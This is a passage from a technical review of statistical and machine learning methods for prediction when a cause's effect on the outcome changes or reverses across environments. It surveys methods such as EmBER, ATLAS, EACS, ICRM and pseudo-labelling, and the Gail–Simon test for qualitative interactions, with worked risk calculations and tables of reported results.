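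EmBER trains several networks together. One estimates the hidden state from the inputs, label and environment. Others estimate which environment a case came from, which label is likely in each environment, and how the label depends on the hidden state. Because the label of a new case is unknown, EmBER averages over the possible labels to make a prediction. Slavutsky and colleagues show that their training objective is the sum of a separate objective for each environment and a term that compares environments. That term follows from the probability model, so developers don't have to choose a penalty as they do with IRM.

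The main simulation used to test EmBER contains something close to a sign reversal. The hidden state is an angle, and two of the inputs are noisy readings of its sine and cosine. Neighbouring environments are a full turn apart, so these inputs look the same in both. But the label depends on half the angle, so the same readings indicate opposite labels in neighbouring environments. Another input rises slowly with the angle, which helps identify the environment. With six training environments of 500 cases each, EmBER classified 92.8% of cases in new environments correctly. Pooled training, IRM and two other invariance methods all scored between 57% and 59%.

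The researchers then changed the simulation and replaced EmBER's learned environment weights with equal weights or the true ones.

| Accuracy | Stronger clue | 100 inputs instead of 10 | 36 environments instead of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmBER | 93.5% | 88.2% | 93.2% |
| True weights at test time | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Equal weights at test time | 61.4% | 57.9% | 64.3% |
| Equal weights throughout | 57.1% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
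| Pooled training | 57.2% | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Best possible | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

With equal weights, nearly all the advantage disappears, so the method depends on recognising the environment. This is easy in the simulation, where neighbouring environments differed on the clue by about six times the noise level even before the researchers strengthened it. The clue is in effect a moderator, and with 36 environments the pooled network also learned to use it. With 1,000 inputs, most of them noise, EmBER's accuracy fell to 53%, no better than the other methods.

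If x1 and x2 are the only inputs, the running example contains no such clue. EmBER's ideal weights would then equal each environment's share of the data, and its average prediction would be the same as in pooled training.

EmBER also had the best average result in three real applications, each with one held-out environment. For sepsis, the table gives the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops it above a random patient who does not.

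| Task | Environments | EmBER | IRM | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling quasars from stars | regions of the sky | 92.1 ± 0.7% | 89.1 ± 0.3% | 89.7 ± 0.1% |
| Detecting bowel cancer from gut bacteria | patient cohorts | 59.1 ± 2.7% | 58.8 ± 1.1% | 58.7 ± 1.6% |
| Predicting sepsis in intensive care | groups of hospital units | 0.740 ± 0.008 | 0.724 ± 0.012 | 0.692 ± 0.017 |

The clearest result is for quasars, where EmBER gave its largest weight to the same training region for every test object, the one whose data most resembled the test data. For sepsis, EmBER clearly beat pooled training, but its lead over IRM was not statistically significant.

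On the cancer task, the methods were about equally accurate, but EmBER gave better probabilities. Its average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.85, compared with 1.69 for pooled training. But giving every patient a 50% chance of cancer would have a lower log loss, 0.69, so EmBER's advantage was only that it was less overconfident than its rivals. None of the three tasks tests whether EmBER can handle a cause that reverses its effect, and the method assumes that the rule from hidden state to label never changes.

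### When records differ but effects do not

Some apparent reversals come from the way people record data. Suppose a hidden quantity t always raises y by one unit, but some hospitals record it as x2 = t and others as x2 = −t. The data are then the same as in the running example, although the effect of t is the same in every hospital.

Gu, Liao and Cai (2026) address differences in recording in *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS*. Hospitals may use different coding systems, for example, so patients in the same condition can have very different records. ATLAS models the inputs in environment e as

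X = B·F_shared + A_e·F_specific + noise.

The F terms are hidden factors, such as aspects of a patient's health. The matrix B describes how the shared factors appear in the records and is the same in every environment. A_e describes how the other factors appear and depends on the environment. ATLAS assumes that every factor used to predict the outcome has the same effect in all environments.

To separate the factors, ATLAS first finds the directions in which each environment's inputs vary most. If each environment has two factors, one shared and one specific, these directions span a plane. The planes tilt differently across environments but all contain the shared factor's direction, so ATLAS can find that direction where the planes intersect. It then uses regression to remove traces of the specific factors from its estimate of the shared ones.

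We cannot tell from the inputs alone which specific factor in one hospital corresponds to which in another, or even whether its sign is the same. ATLAS uses auxiliary labels to match the factors. These labels are rough measurements that are related to the outcome but easier to obtain. Gu and colleagues prove that if a new environment has no auxiliary labels, the best worst-case prediction uses only the shared factors.

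ATLAS would not detect the simple reversal in the running example. It identifies a specific factor by the fact that the factor affects a different combination of inputs in each environment. Recording t as −t leaves it on the same input, x2, so ATLAS would treat it as shared and estimate a single effect for it, which would average out to zero if half the hospitals reversed the sign.

The researchers tested ATLAS on hospital records of 8,095 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The task was to use 3,539 inputs to predict whether the disease would be at least moderately active about a year later. Only 904 visits had labels from manual review, but a language model had extracted auxiliary measurements from doctors' notes for about 174,500 visits. Training used visits from 2009 to 2018. The scores below are ranking probabilities, like those for sepsis, so random guessing scores 0.5.

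| Test year | Lasso on all inputs | Shared factors only | ATLAS without separating shared factors | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.473 | 0.575 | 0.612 | 0.601 |
| 2020 | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| 2021 | 0.445 | 0.682 | 0.649 | 0.736 |
| Average | 0.497 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.630 |

Matching the specific factors worked better than using the shared factors alone in all three years. The benefit of separating the factors first is less certain because it depends entirely on the 2021 results. With so few manual labels, a difference of 0.018 in the average could easily be due to chance.

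### Costs of fitting each environment

Dividing the data by environment leaves less for each estimate. Suppose y has 100 stable causes besides x2, all independent with variance 1, and there are ten environments with 200 cases each. A separate regression in each environment estimates 101 weights from 200 cases and has an expected risk of about 2.03 on new cases. Dropping x2 gives a risk of 2 if the other weights are estimated perfectly, so the estimation error in the separate regressions cancels the benefit of learning x2's sign. Sharing the 100 stable weights and fitting only x2's weight in each environment reduces the risk to about 1.06. The theory of ATLAS has the same pattern. As environments are added, the main error in selecting the relevant shared factors shrinks, but the corresponding error for specific factors does not, because ATLAS has to match those separately in each environment.

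Sharing weights therefore works best when developers know which effects are stable. If they mistakenly share the weight on a cause whose effect reverses, they treat that cause just as pooled training does. If they let every weight vary, they need enough data in each environment to estimate them all.

Experts may also fail to specialise. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained every expert to copy its input, so that all started from a similar position. Without this step, only one run in ten went reasonably well. In the others, one expert could win images with many different alterations early on, and the rest could not catch up even with five times as much training. The number of experts also matters. With sixteen experts for ten alterations, six won no images and could be removed. With only six experts, the digit classifier's accuracy on restored images never exceeded 72%.

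*Self-Routed Tensor Adapters for Parameter-Efficient Universal Visual Adaptation* (2026) points out that a separate router can require extra weights and computation, and can assign experts redundantly. Its method instead calculates the mixture from the adapter's internal representation.

A new environment may also need a rule that no expert has learned. Mixing experts with weights of +1 and −1 on x2 can produce any weight in between, so a mixture of 75% and 25% is right when c is 0.5. But if c is 2, the best available weight is 1, which gives a risk of 2 instead of 1, and choosing the expert with weight −1 gives an even higher risk.

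### The return of shortcuts

Invariance methods detect shortcuts by comparing environments. An expert fitted to one environment can't make this comparison, so it uses any input that improves its predictions there. In the running example, this includes x3, an effect of the label.

When every variance is 1, an expert for c = +1 that can use all three inputs learns to predict

(x1 + x2 + x3)/2.

Its risk is 0.5, half that of the causal weights (1, 1, 0). Now suppose that x3 becomes −y + noise, while x1 and x2 affect y as before. Writing n for the noise in y and n3 for the noise in x3, the expert's error is

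y − (x1 + x2 + x3)/2 = x1 + x2 + 1.5·n − 0.5·n3.

The variance of this error, and therefore the risk, is 2 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 4.5. The causal weights still have a risk of 1, and always predicting 0 has a risk of 3.

| What happens to x3 | Expert using all three inputs | Causal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| It always reads 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| It becomes −y + noise | 4.5 | 1 |

The expert fails even though it has the correct sign for x2, so a perfect router would not help. Whether to use x3 depends on how often it is likely to change. If x3 either works as before or reverses completely, the expert has the lower average risk as long as reversals occur in fewer than one environment in eight. A developer who cares about the worst case would prefer the causal weights.

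Adding IRMv1's penalty does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Take two environments with c = +1, where x1, x2 and the noise in y each have variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The noise in x3 has variance 1 in both. Suppose the model's weights on x1 and x3 are 0.5 in both environments, but its weight on x2 can differ between them. If the weight on x2 is 0.5 in the first environment and about 0.66 in the second, the penalty is zero in both. The risks are then 0.5 and about 1.35, well below the causal rule's 1 and 4, so the model that uses the shortcut would have the lower training loss.

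This failure occurs because each environment has its own weight on x2, which can adjust until that environment's penalty is zero. Partial invariance avoids the failure by using a single weight on x2 for all the environments in a group.

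## Can a new environment be recognised before labels arrive?

An expert with the right sign for x2 has a risk of 1, half that of a model that drops x2. But a developer who moves a model to a new hospital or website has to choose an expert before seeing any outcomes there. If unlabelled inputs reveal the sign, it is better to let the model depend on the environment. Otherwise, dropping x2 or pooling the data may be the best option.

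### How accurate recognition has to be

Suppose that the model predicts from x1 and x2 only, and that the developer picks either the expert with weights (1, 1) or the one with weights (1, −1). The right expert has a risk of 1 and the wrong one has a risk of 5. If the developer picks correctly with probability q, the average risk is

q·1 + (1 − q)·5 = 5 − 4q.

Dropping x2 gives a risk of 2, so picking an expert is better only if q is above 75%. The threshold is above one half because picking an expert with the wrong sign raises the risk by 3, while picking one with the right sign lowers it by only 1.

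A developer who is unsure can instead average the two experts' predictions, weighting each by the probability that it is right. If c is +1 with probability q, this puts a weight of 2q − 1 on x2, and the average risk is

2 − (2q − 1)².

As with a known rate of reversals, this is never above 2, but q now has to be calibrated. For example, c must be +1 in 80% of the environments where the developer puts the probability at 80%.

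| Probability of the likelier sign | Pick the likelier expert | Weight both experts | Weight both, when the likelier sign is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 2 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.36 | 4.24 |
| 99% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 4.92 |

The last column shows the risk in a single environment where the less likely sign is the true one. Weighting improves the average risk but gives no protection in that environment, so someone who cares only about the worst case would still drop x2.

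The 90% row matches pooled training when one environment in ten is reversed, because pooling effectively weights each expert by how common its sign was in the training data. Recognition is useful only if it improves on that base rate.

Overconfidence can cancel the benefit. Suppose a developer is right 60% of the time but assumes 75%. They then give x2 a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the average risk is 2.05, slightly worse than dropping x2. In general, weighting does worse than dropping x2 when the weight is more than twice what it should be.

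### The causes alone reveal nothing

Because x1 and x2 have the same distribution under both signs, unlabelled cases of them give no information about c, however many there are. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if two labelling rules are compatible with the same distribution of inputs, any test that uses only unlabelled inputs gives each answer as often under one rule as under the other. A test that identifies the correct rule 90% of the time under one is therefore right only 10% of the time under the other.

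*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it is in use, gives the example of road surface features that indicate "safe" when the road is dry and "unsafe" when it is wet. If nothing in the model's input differs between wet and dry roads, the model can't distinguish the two cases. A rain sensor would solve this by measuring the moderator directly.

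### An effect of the label can reveal the sign

The third variable, x3, is an effect of the label, so it contains information about how x2 affects y. Substituting the equation for y into the one for x3 gives

x3 = x1 + c·x2 + noise in y + noise in x3.

Since x2 is independent of the other terms and has variance 1, the covariance of x2 and x3 is c. The developer can estimate the sign of c by multiplying x2 by x3 in each unlabelled case, adding up the products and taking the sign of the total.

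In the review example, x3 is the number of readers who buy the product, which can be counted without anyone reading the reviews and recording their verdicts. If products whose reviews contain "unpredictable" sell better than others, the word is probably praise on that site.

Few cases are enough. If all the variables are normally distributed, the test performs as follows.

| Unlabelled cases | Chance of the right sign | Risk of the chosen expert |
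|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.33 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 87% | 1.51 |
| 10 | 95% | 1.20 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.04 |

Two cases are the break-even point, and with twenty the developer does almost as well as someone who knows the sign.

The same data can provide a calibrated probability for weighting the experts. If both signs are equally likely at the start, the log odds that c is +1 are the sum of x2·(x3 − x1) over the unlabelled cases. For example, a sum of 3 gives a 95% probability that c is +1 and a weight of 0.91 on x2.

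The chosen expert predicts from x1 and x2 alone, but the choice depends on x3 being produced in the usual way. If x3 becomes −y + noise, its covariance with x2 becomes −c, and the test points to the wrong expert. With twenty cases, it picks the wrong one 99% of the time, for a risk of 4.96, and more cases raise that error rate further. If x3 reverses independently of c, picking an expert this way beats dropping x2 only when x3 reverses in fewer than a quarter of new environments.

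Other changes to x3 are impossible to detect from the inputs. Suppose c is +1 but x2 now also affects x3 directly, so that x3 becomes y − 2·x2 + noise. Then x1, x2 and x3 have the same joint distribution as in an ordinary environment where c is −1.

### When unlabelled data help in general

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a general principle that explains the difference between x2 and x3. It assumes that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. If the inputs cause the label, extra unlabelled inputs therefore contain no information about the labelling rule. If the label causes the inputs, the distribution of the inputs depends on both the label's distribution and the mechanism that produces the inputs, so it can contain information about the labelling rule. For example,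 a person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and images of the same digit tend to form a cluster.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results on semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. One earlier study had tested it on 31 regression datasets. In the seven where they judged the label to be a cause of some inputs, unlabelled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.016). In the nine where they judged the inputs to be causes of the label, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). The classification is subjective, and nine datasets are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the results fit the principle.

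Later work by Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, derives how fast the excess risk in a new environment shrinks as data grows. When the label causes the inputs, the excess risk typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled cases from that environment. When the inputs cause the label, it shrinks as the number of labelled cases from the old environment grows, but only if the labelling rule stays the same, which it does not when a cause reverses its effect. Many real tables, including the running example, contain both causes and effects of the label. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, develop methods for such tables that use unlabelled data to help learn a causal model, which then generates extra labelled examples.

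An environment can also change the distribution of inputs that are not effects of the label. Suppose x1 has a mean of 0 in environments where c is +1 and a mean of 1 where c is −1. A developer who guesses the sign from a single value of x1 is right 69% of the time, which is below the break-even point. Averaging four cases raises this to 84%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 98%. If the difference in means were half as large, the developer would need four times as many cases for the same accuracy. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) found the same pattern in a simulation where the environments overlapped too much for one input to identify them. The method needed more inputs when the environments' means were closer together.

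This kind of trace is less trustworthy than an effect of the label, because nothing in the mechanism connects the mean of x1 to the sign of c. The two merely went together in the training environments, so the trace is a shortcut for recognising environments and can fail like other shortcuts. Ten training environments provide only ten examples of the association, however many cases each contains.

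### Choosing inputs by their distribution

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use unlabelled data to choose a model's inputs. They start from Nastl and Hardt's finding that models restricted to causal inputs often predict worse than models with all the inputs. Their explanation is that tables often omit some of the label's causes, and other variables can stand in for them. Such a proxy is useful as long as its link to the missing cause holds.

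Their main example has a hidden cause u, an observed cause x1 and a proxy p:

y = u + x1 + noise

p = u − x1 + noise

All the independent terms have variance 1. A model that uses only x1 has a risk of 2, while the best linear model with both inputs, 1.5·x1 + 0.5·p, has a risk of 1.5. But enough added noise in p makes the second model worse than the first. That noise also raises the variance of p relative to that of x1, so the developer can detect the problem without labels.

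The method, EACS, learns this rule from many training environments. It fits one model to the pooled data for each subset of the inputs, then measures each model's error in each environment. It then trains a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose a model based on variances, correlations and other summaries of an environment's inputs. In a new environment, the selector needs only unlabelled cases. In a simulation with 60 test environments, EACS had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both inputs and 3.38 for using only the observed cause.

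Zuo and Wang also show where any such method must fail. Adding noise to the hidden cause u raises the variance of p by the same amount as adding noise to p itself, and changes nothing else in the observed inputs. The effects on prediction are opposite. With added noise of variance 4, the two models above have these risks:

| Where the noise enters | Using x1 only | Using x1 and p |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden cause u | 6 | 2.5 |
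| The proxy p | 2 | 2.5 |

In the first case, the extra variation in p also affects y, so p becomes more useful. In the second, that variation is irrelevant to y, so the developer should drop p. Since x1 and p have the same distribution in both cases, no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. Zuo and Wang confirm this in simulations, where EACS's error fell between those of the two fixed models. They conclude that a developer needs other information, such as knowledge of which changes are likely.

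The theory assumes that the equation for y never changes, so it does not cover a cause that reverses its effect. The method would still help in some cases. Suppose one environment in ten is reversed, and the selector uses the covariance of x2 and x3 to choose between pooled models with weights (1, 0.8) and (1, 0). It would drop x2 in the reversed environment and keep it elsewhere, for an average risk of 1.14, compared with 1.36 for pooled training. But if half the environments are reversed, the pooled weight on x2 is 0. Neither model then uses x2, so even recognising every environment correctly would not reduce the risk.

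Zuo and Wang compare EACS with a more flexible model that multiplies the inputs by the summaries, so every weight can change with the environment. In the running example, this model could multiply x2 by its covariance with x3 and so get the sign right everywhere. But it has to learn from the training environments how each weight should change. In the simulation, its error was 1.81, lower than that of EACS, but it rose to 3.02 when eight irrelevant inputs were added, while the error of EACS stayed at 2.15. The flexible model also did worse than EACS when the shifts in training were much weaker than those in the test.

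Two applications to real data gave modest gains. The first predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington from the weather, treating each day as an environment. The mean squared error was 35.08 for ordinary regression, 33.78 for EACS and 30.37 for the flexible model. Invariant causal prediction found no set of inputs that was stable across days, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44.

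The second application used about 1.66 million census records to predict the logarithm of income, with each US state and Puerto Rico as an environment. EACS had an error of 0.6140 and the flexible model 0.6134, compared with 0.6165 for ordinary regression. These improvements of about half a percent were much smaller than the differences between groups of test states. When the researchers replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed one, the flexible model's error rose to 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The flexible model's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression and 0.89 for EACS. EACS avoided such a large error because it can only weaken or drop inputs, so it cannot extrapolate a weight to an extreme value.

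### Learning to read the context

Developers may not know which summaries to compute. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) train a network to learn which ones to use, drawing on the ability of language models to adapt to the text they are given without changing their weights. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), trains a transformer on sequences of inputs from one environment at a time. The network predicts each input's label from that input and the earlier, unlabelled ones. In a new environment, its predictions can improve as more inputs arrive.

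Gupta and colleagues prove that the ideal ICRM model is the same as the pooled model when it has no context, and matches the best model for a training environment when it has unlimited context from that environment. The second result assumes that the context eventually determines everything about the environment that matters for the prediction. The assumption fails if x1 and x2 are the only inputs, and ICRM then remains a pooled model however long the context is.

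Another ICRM theorem covers new environments where the label causes the inputs and each class forms a normally distributed cluster. Unlabelled inputs can show where the clusters are, but not which class each one belongs to. ICRM has to infer that from the most similar training environment. The theorem therefore applies only if the new environment resembles some training environment more than it resembles any training environment with the two labels swapped. Swapping the labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled context could reveal the swap.

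ICRM beat pooled training on four image datasets. As a control, the researchers trained a version on sequences that mixed all the environments, so that the context did not identify any one of them.

| Dataset and environments | Pooled training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 context images | Trained on mixed sequences, 25 context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, by writer | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
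| Rotated digits, by angle | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| Tumour images, by hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Corrupted photographs, by type of corruption | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The first two rows are good evidence that a model can recognise a new environment without labels. ICRM had no advantage without context, did better when given other images by the same writer or at the same angle, and lost most or all of its advantage when the training sequences mixed environments. It also raised accuracy for the worst writer from 59.0% with pooled training to 69.3%. Handwriting is an effect of the character the writer intended, so the principle of Schölkopf and colleagues predicts that unlabelled data will help here.

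On the other two datasets, nearly all the gain was present before the network had seen any context, so recognising the environment cannot explain it. Much of the tumour result may come from a weak baseline. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that a lower learning rate and shorter training improved pooled training on the same dataset, Camelyon17, from around 70% to around 90%.

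Gupta and colleagues warn that a model of this kind could also adapt towards shortcuts that happen to predict well in some environments. In the running example, a network that receives x3 as context would normally also receive it as an input for prediction. It could then learn the sign of x2 from x3 and still rely on x3 itself, which carries the same risks as in any expert that uses an effect of the label.

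### Labels supplied by a stable feature

Eastwood and colleagues use a stable feature to guess the labels of unlabelled data in the new environment. They then use these guesses, called pseudo-labels, to learn how an unstable feature relates to the label there.

Coloured MNIST shows how this works. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment, while the meaning of the colour changes. Suppose that in a new environment only 10% of red digits have the label 1. A model that uses shape alone will give the label 1 to 75% of those and, by mistake, to 25% of the rest:

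0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30.

The developer sees only the 30%, but can work backwards because the accuracy of the shape model is known from training. If ε0 and ε1 are its accuracies on cases whose true labels are 0 and 1, the correction is

true share = (pseudo-label share + ε0 − 1) / (ε0 + ε1 − 1).

In this example, the result is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.10, which is correct. The method then combines the evidence from colour and shape. It can become more accurate than the model that supplied the pseudo-labels, because errors in those labels are unrelated to colour and average out.

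On Coloured MNIST, the stable model alone reached 70.6% in the reversed test environment. Adapting to the colours without labels raised this to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled data from that environment. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added between two and three points for each style. Adaptation gave no gain on the tumour images once Eastwood and colleagues had tuned every method properly. IRM and pooled training performed equally well there, which suggests that the dataset contains no harmful shortcut for a stable model to correct.

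The correction requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among cases with the same label. Colour in Coloured MNIST meets this condition because it depends only on the label. The method also raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% in a simulation that violated the condition, but the unstable feature there was still an effect of the label. Eastwood and colleagues show that under their assumptions, with no hidden common causes, the unstable feature must be an effect of the label.

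Pseudo-labels therefore can't be used to learn the effect of a reversing cause. Pseudo-labels based on x1 are unrelated to x2, because x1 and x2 are independent, so a model trained on them would give x2 a weight of 0 whether c is +1 or −1. This again amounts to dropping x2. Eastwood and colleagues give a similar counterexample with two independent coin flips, A and B, each recorded as 0 or 1. In one world the label is 1 when both are 1, and in the other it is 1 when A is 1 and B is 0. The two worlds have the same inputs and the same relation between A and the label, but opposite relations between B and the label.

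The idea can still help indirectly by making the covariance test more robust. In the running example, x1 always raises y, so if x3 reverses and becomes −y + noise, its covariance with x1 changes from +1 to −1. A developer who checks that covariance first would notice the reversal and could flip the result of the test on x2. This recovers c whether or not x3 has reversed, but it assumes that x1 is stable and that x3 depends on x1 and x2 only through y.

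### What a few labels buy

People can also tell a model that the rule has changed. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* notes that its impossibility result covers only unlabelled images. Its method receives a revised description of the classes and a few examples labelled under the new rule.

The running example needs very few labels. For each labelled case, the developer subtracts x1 from y and multiplies the result by x2, then adds up these products and takes the sign of the total. One random labelled case gives the right sign 75% of the time, which is the break-even point. Five cases give the right sign 96% of the time, for a risk of 1.15, and ten reduce the risk to 1.02. Unlike the covariance test, this method works however x3 behaves.

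Choosing between two ready-made experts takes fewer labels than fitting a new model. The table shows the average risk on further cases from the same environment.

| Labelled cases | Choose between the two experts | Fit only the weight on x2 | Fit both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.29 |

The experts have this advantage only if one of them is right. If c is −0.3 in the new environment, the better expert has a risk of 1.49 no matter how many labels the developer collects, but fitting the weight on x2 to ten labelled cases gives a risk of about 1.13.

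Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, build a network around the middle option. Its prediction in environment e is

f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e·h(X),

where g is a predictor shared by all environments, h contains the features whose meaning changes, and M_e is a small linear correction. After training, a few labelled cases from a new environment are enough to fit the correction, because it has few weights.

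Jiang and Veitch separate the two parts by training g and h to be unrelated among cases with the same label. This suits their setting, where the label affects the inputs, but not one where an input affects the label and that effect can reverse. Although x1 and x2 are independent overall, they are related once y is known. If c is +1 and y is high, a low x1 makes a high x2 more likely. Their average covariance given y is −c/3, so the training penalty would discourage the network from putting x1 in g and x2 in h. A developer who already suspects that x2 is the reversing cause could assign it to h by hand and use the same correction.

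The developer can also learn the sign from fewer labels by choosing cases where x2 is far from 0. Labelling a case with x2 = 2 reveals the sign 98% of the time, while labelling one with x2 close to 0 reveals almost nothing about it. On a new review site, the most useful reviews to label first would be those that use "unpredictable" most often.

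## How often real causes reverse their effect

We can guard against a reversal by dropping x2 or by collecting labels at every new site, but this is worth doing only if real causes reverse often enough or if the reversals do enough harm.

### What counts as a reversal

A coefficient that changes sign between two environments is weak evidence that a cause has reversed its effect, because the change may be sampling noise. Suppose an input always raises the outcome by 0.1, and a regression in each environment estimates this effect with a standard error of 0.1. Each estimate has a 16% chance of being negative, so with ten environments, the chance that at least one is negative is 82%.

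A hidden cause can also flip a coefficient, however much data there is. Suppose

x2 = u + noise

y = x2 − 3u + noise,

where nobody records u and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising x2 by one unit raises y by one unit everywhere. But if the variance of u is v, the best weight on x2 alone is 1 − 3v/(v + 1), which is +0.4 when v is 0.25 and −0.5 when v is 1. The sign changes because u varies more in the second environment, although every mechanism is the same.

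*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates a related problem. The outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards because the average of a hidden cause differs between environments. IRM made a similar mistake. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, to the regression recovered the right direction.

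Analysts can create false reversals by comparing the wrong groups. Among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others, which makes smoking look protective. This happens because low birth weight also has more dangerous causes, such as birth defects, and a small baby whose mother smoked is less likely to have one of those. In *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025) call birth weight a bad control, a variable that biases the estimate when analysts adjust for it. They cite a finding that up to two thirds of empirical political science studies that make causal claims include a bad control.

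Randomisation removes these distortions. If an experimenter sets x2 by coin flip, it is unrelated to u, and its estimated effect is +1 in both environments. But a trial still measures an average effect, which can reverse when only the mix of patients changes.

The method of De Bartolomeis and colleagues can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect in each environment without an experiment, even when the effect has opposite signs in different environments. It requires that the mechanism for either the treatment or the outcome be the same in every environment, and that all of that variable's direct causes be recorded. For example, if doctors in every hospital prescribe a drug by the same rule, and the records contain everything the rule uses, analysts can estimate the drug's effect separately in each hospital. The method also requires that the hospitals differ enough in other ways and that no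 recorded variable lies on the path from treatment to outcome.

### The Gail–Simon test

Statisticians call a difference between groups in the size of an effect a quantitative interaction, and a difference in its direction a qualitative interaction. Even in a randomised trial, some groups will show effects of opposite sign by chance. Gail and Simon published the standard test for qualitative interactions in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have true effects of opposite sign.

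For each group i, the analyst divides the estimated effect by its standard error to get Z_i, and then computes

Q⁺ = the sum of Z_i² over groups with a positive estimate

Q⁻ = the sum of Z_i² over groups with a negative estimate

T = the smaller of Q⁺ and Q⁻.

A large T means there is strong evidence in both directions. If all the estimates have the same sign, T is 0.

A textbook chapter, *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes*, applies the test to a breast cancer trial that compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus tamoxifen. Patients are grouped by age and by the level of progesterone receptor in the tumour. The effect is the difference between treatments in the share of patients alive and disease-free after three years, and it is positive in groups that did better without tamoxifen.

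| Group | Effect | Standard error | Z | Z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low receptor, under 50 | +0.163 | 0.079 | 2.07 | 4.28 |
| Low receptor, 50 or over | −0.114 | 0.069 | −1.65 | 2.74 |
| High receptor, under 50 | −0.047 | 0.061 | −0.77 | 0.59 |
| High receptor, 50 or over | −0.151 | 0.055 | −2.76 | 7.62 |

Q⁺ is 4.28 and Q⁻ is about 10.9, so T is 4.28. To convert this to a p-value, the test assumes the situation that most easily imitates a reversal: one group has a very large effect and the others have none. Each of the other estimates then has an even chance of pointing the wrong way. With k groups,

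p = Σ_h C(k − 1, h) · (1/2)^(k−1) · P(χ²_h > T), for h from 1 to k − 1,

where C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h of the other groups, and χ²_h is a sum of h squared standard normal variables. Here that gives 3/8 × 0.039 + 3/8 × 0.118 + 1/8 × 0.233 = 0.088.

The ordinary interaction test, whose null hypothesis is that all four effects are equal, gives p = 0.01. The trial therefore provides fairly strong evidence that the effect of tamoxifen varies, but only weak evidence that it reverses. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* cites a large meta-analysis that also suggests a difference in size rather than direction, since tamoxifen helped patients both with and without oestrogen receptors, but helped those with them more. The comparison is not exact because the trial grouped patients by a different receptor.

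The Gail–Simon test often misses real reversals. With two groups, it rejects at the 5% level only if one group's Z value is above 1.645 and the other's is below −1.645. If a treatment helps one group by two standard errors and harms the other by the same amount, the test detects the reversal 41% of the time, while the ordinary test detects a difference between the groups' effects 81% of the time. Raising the Gail–Simon test's detection rate to 80% takes about twice as many patients. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the usual tests for reversals as "not very powerful". A shortage of confirmed reversals in medicine is therefore only moderate evidence that they are rare.

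### Tables of people and places

The broadest evidence of change comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models in one place or period and tested them in another, using three census tasks, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They divided each fall in accuracy into the part due to a change in the inputs, such as a larger share of older people, and the part due to a change in how the label depends on the inputs. They measured the second part by comparing the two settings on the kinds of case found in both.

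| Task and move | Fall in accuracy | Share from a changed relation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
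| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last shift by changing the age mix within California. In 87% of 169 pairs of environments where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation explained over half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives 80%). This percentage does not apply to shifts in general, because these pairs all had large losses. When Liu and colleagues moved models between demographic groups in five commonly used tables, for example from white men to non-white women, the models made only slightly more errors than the best model for the new group.

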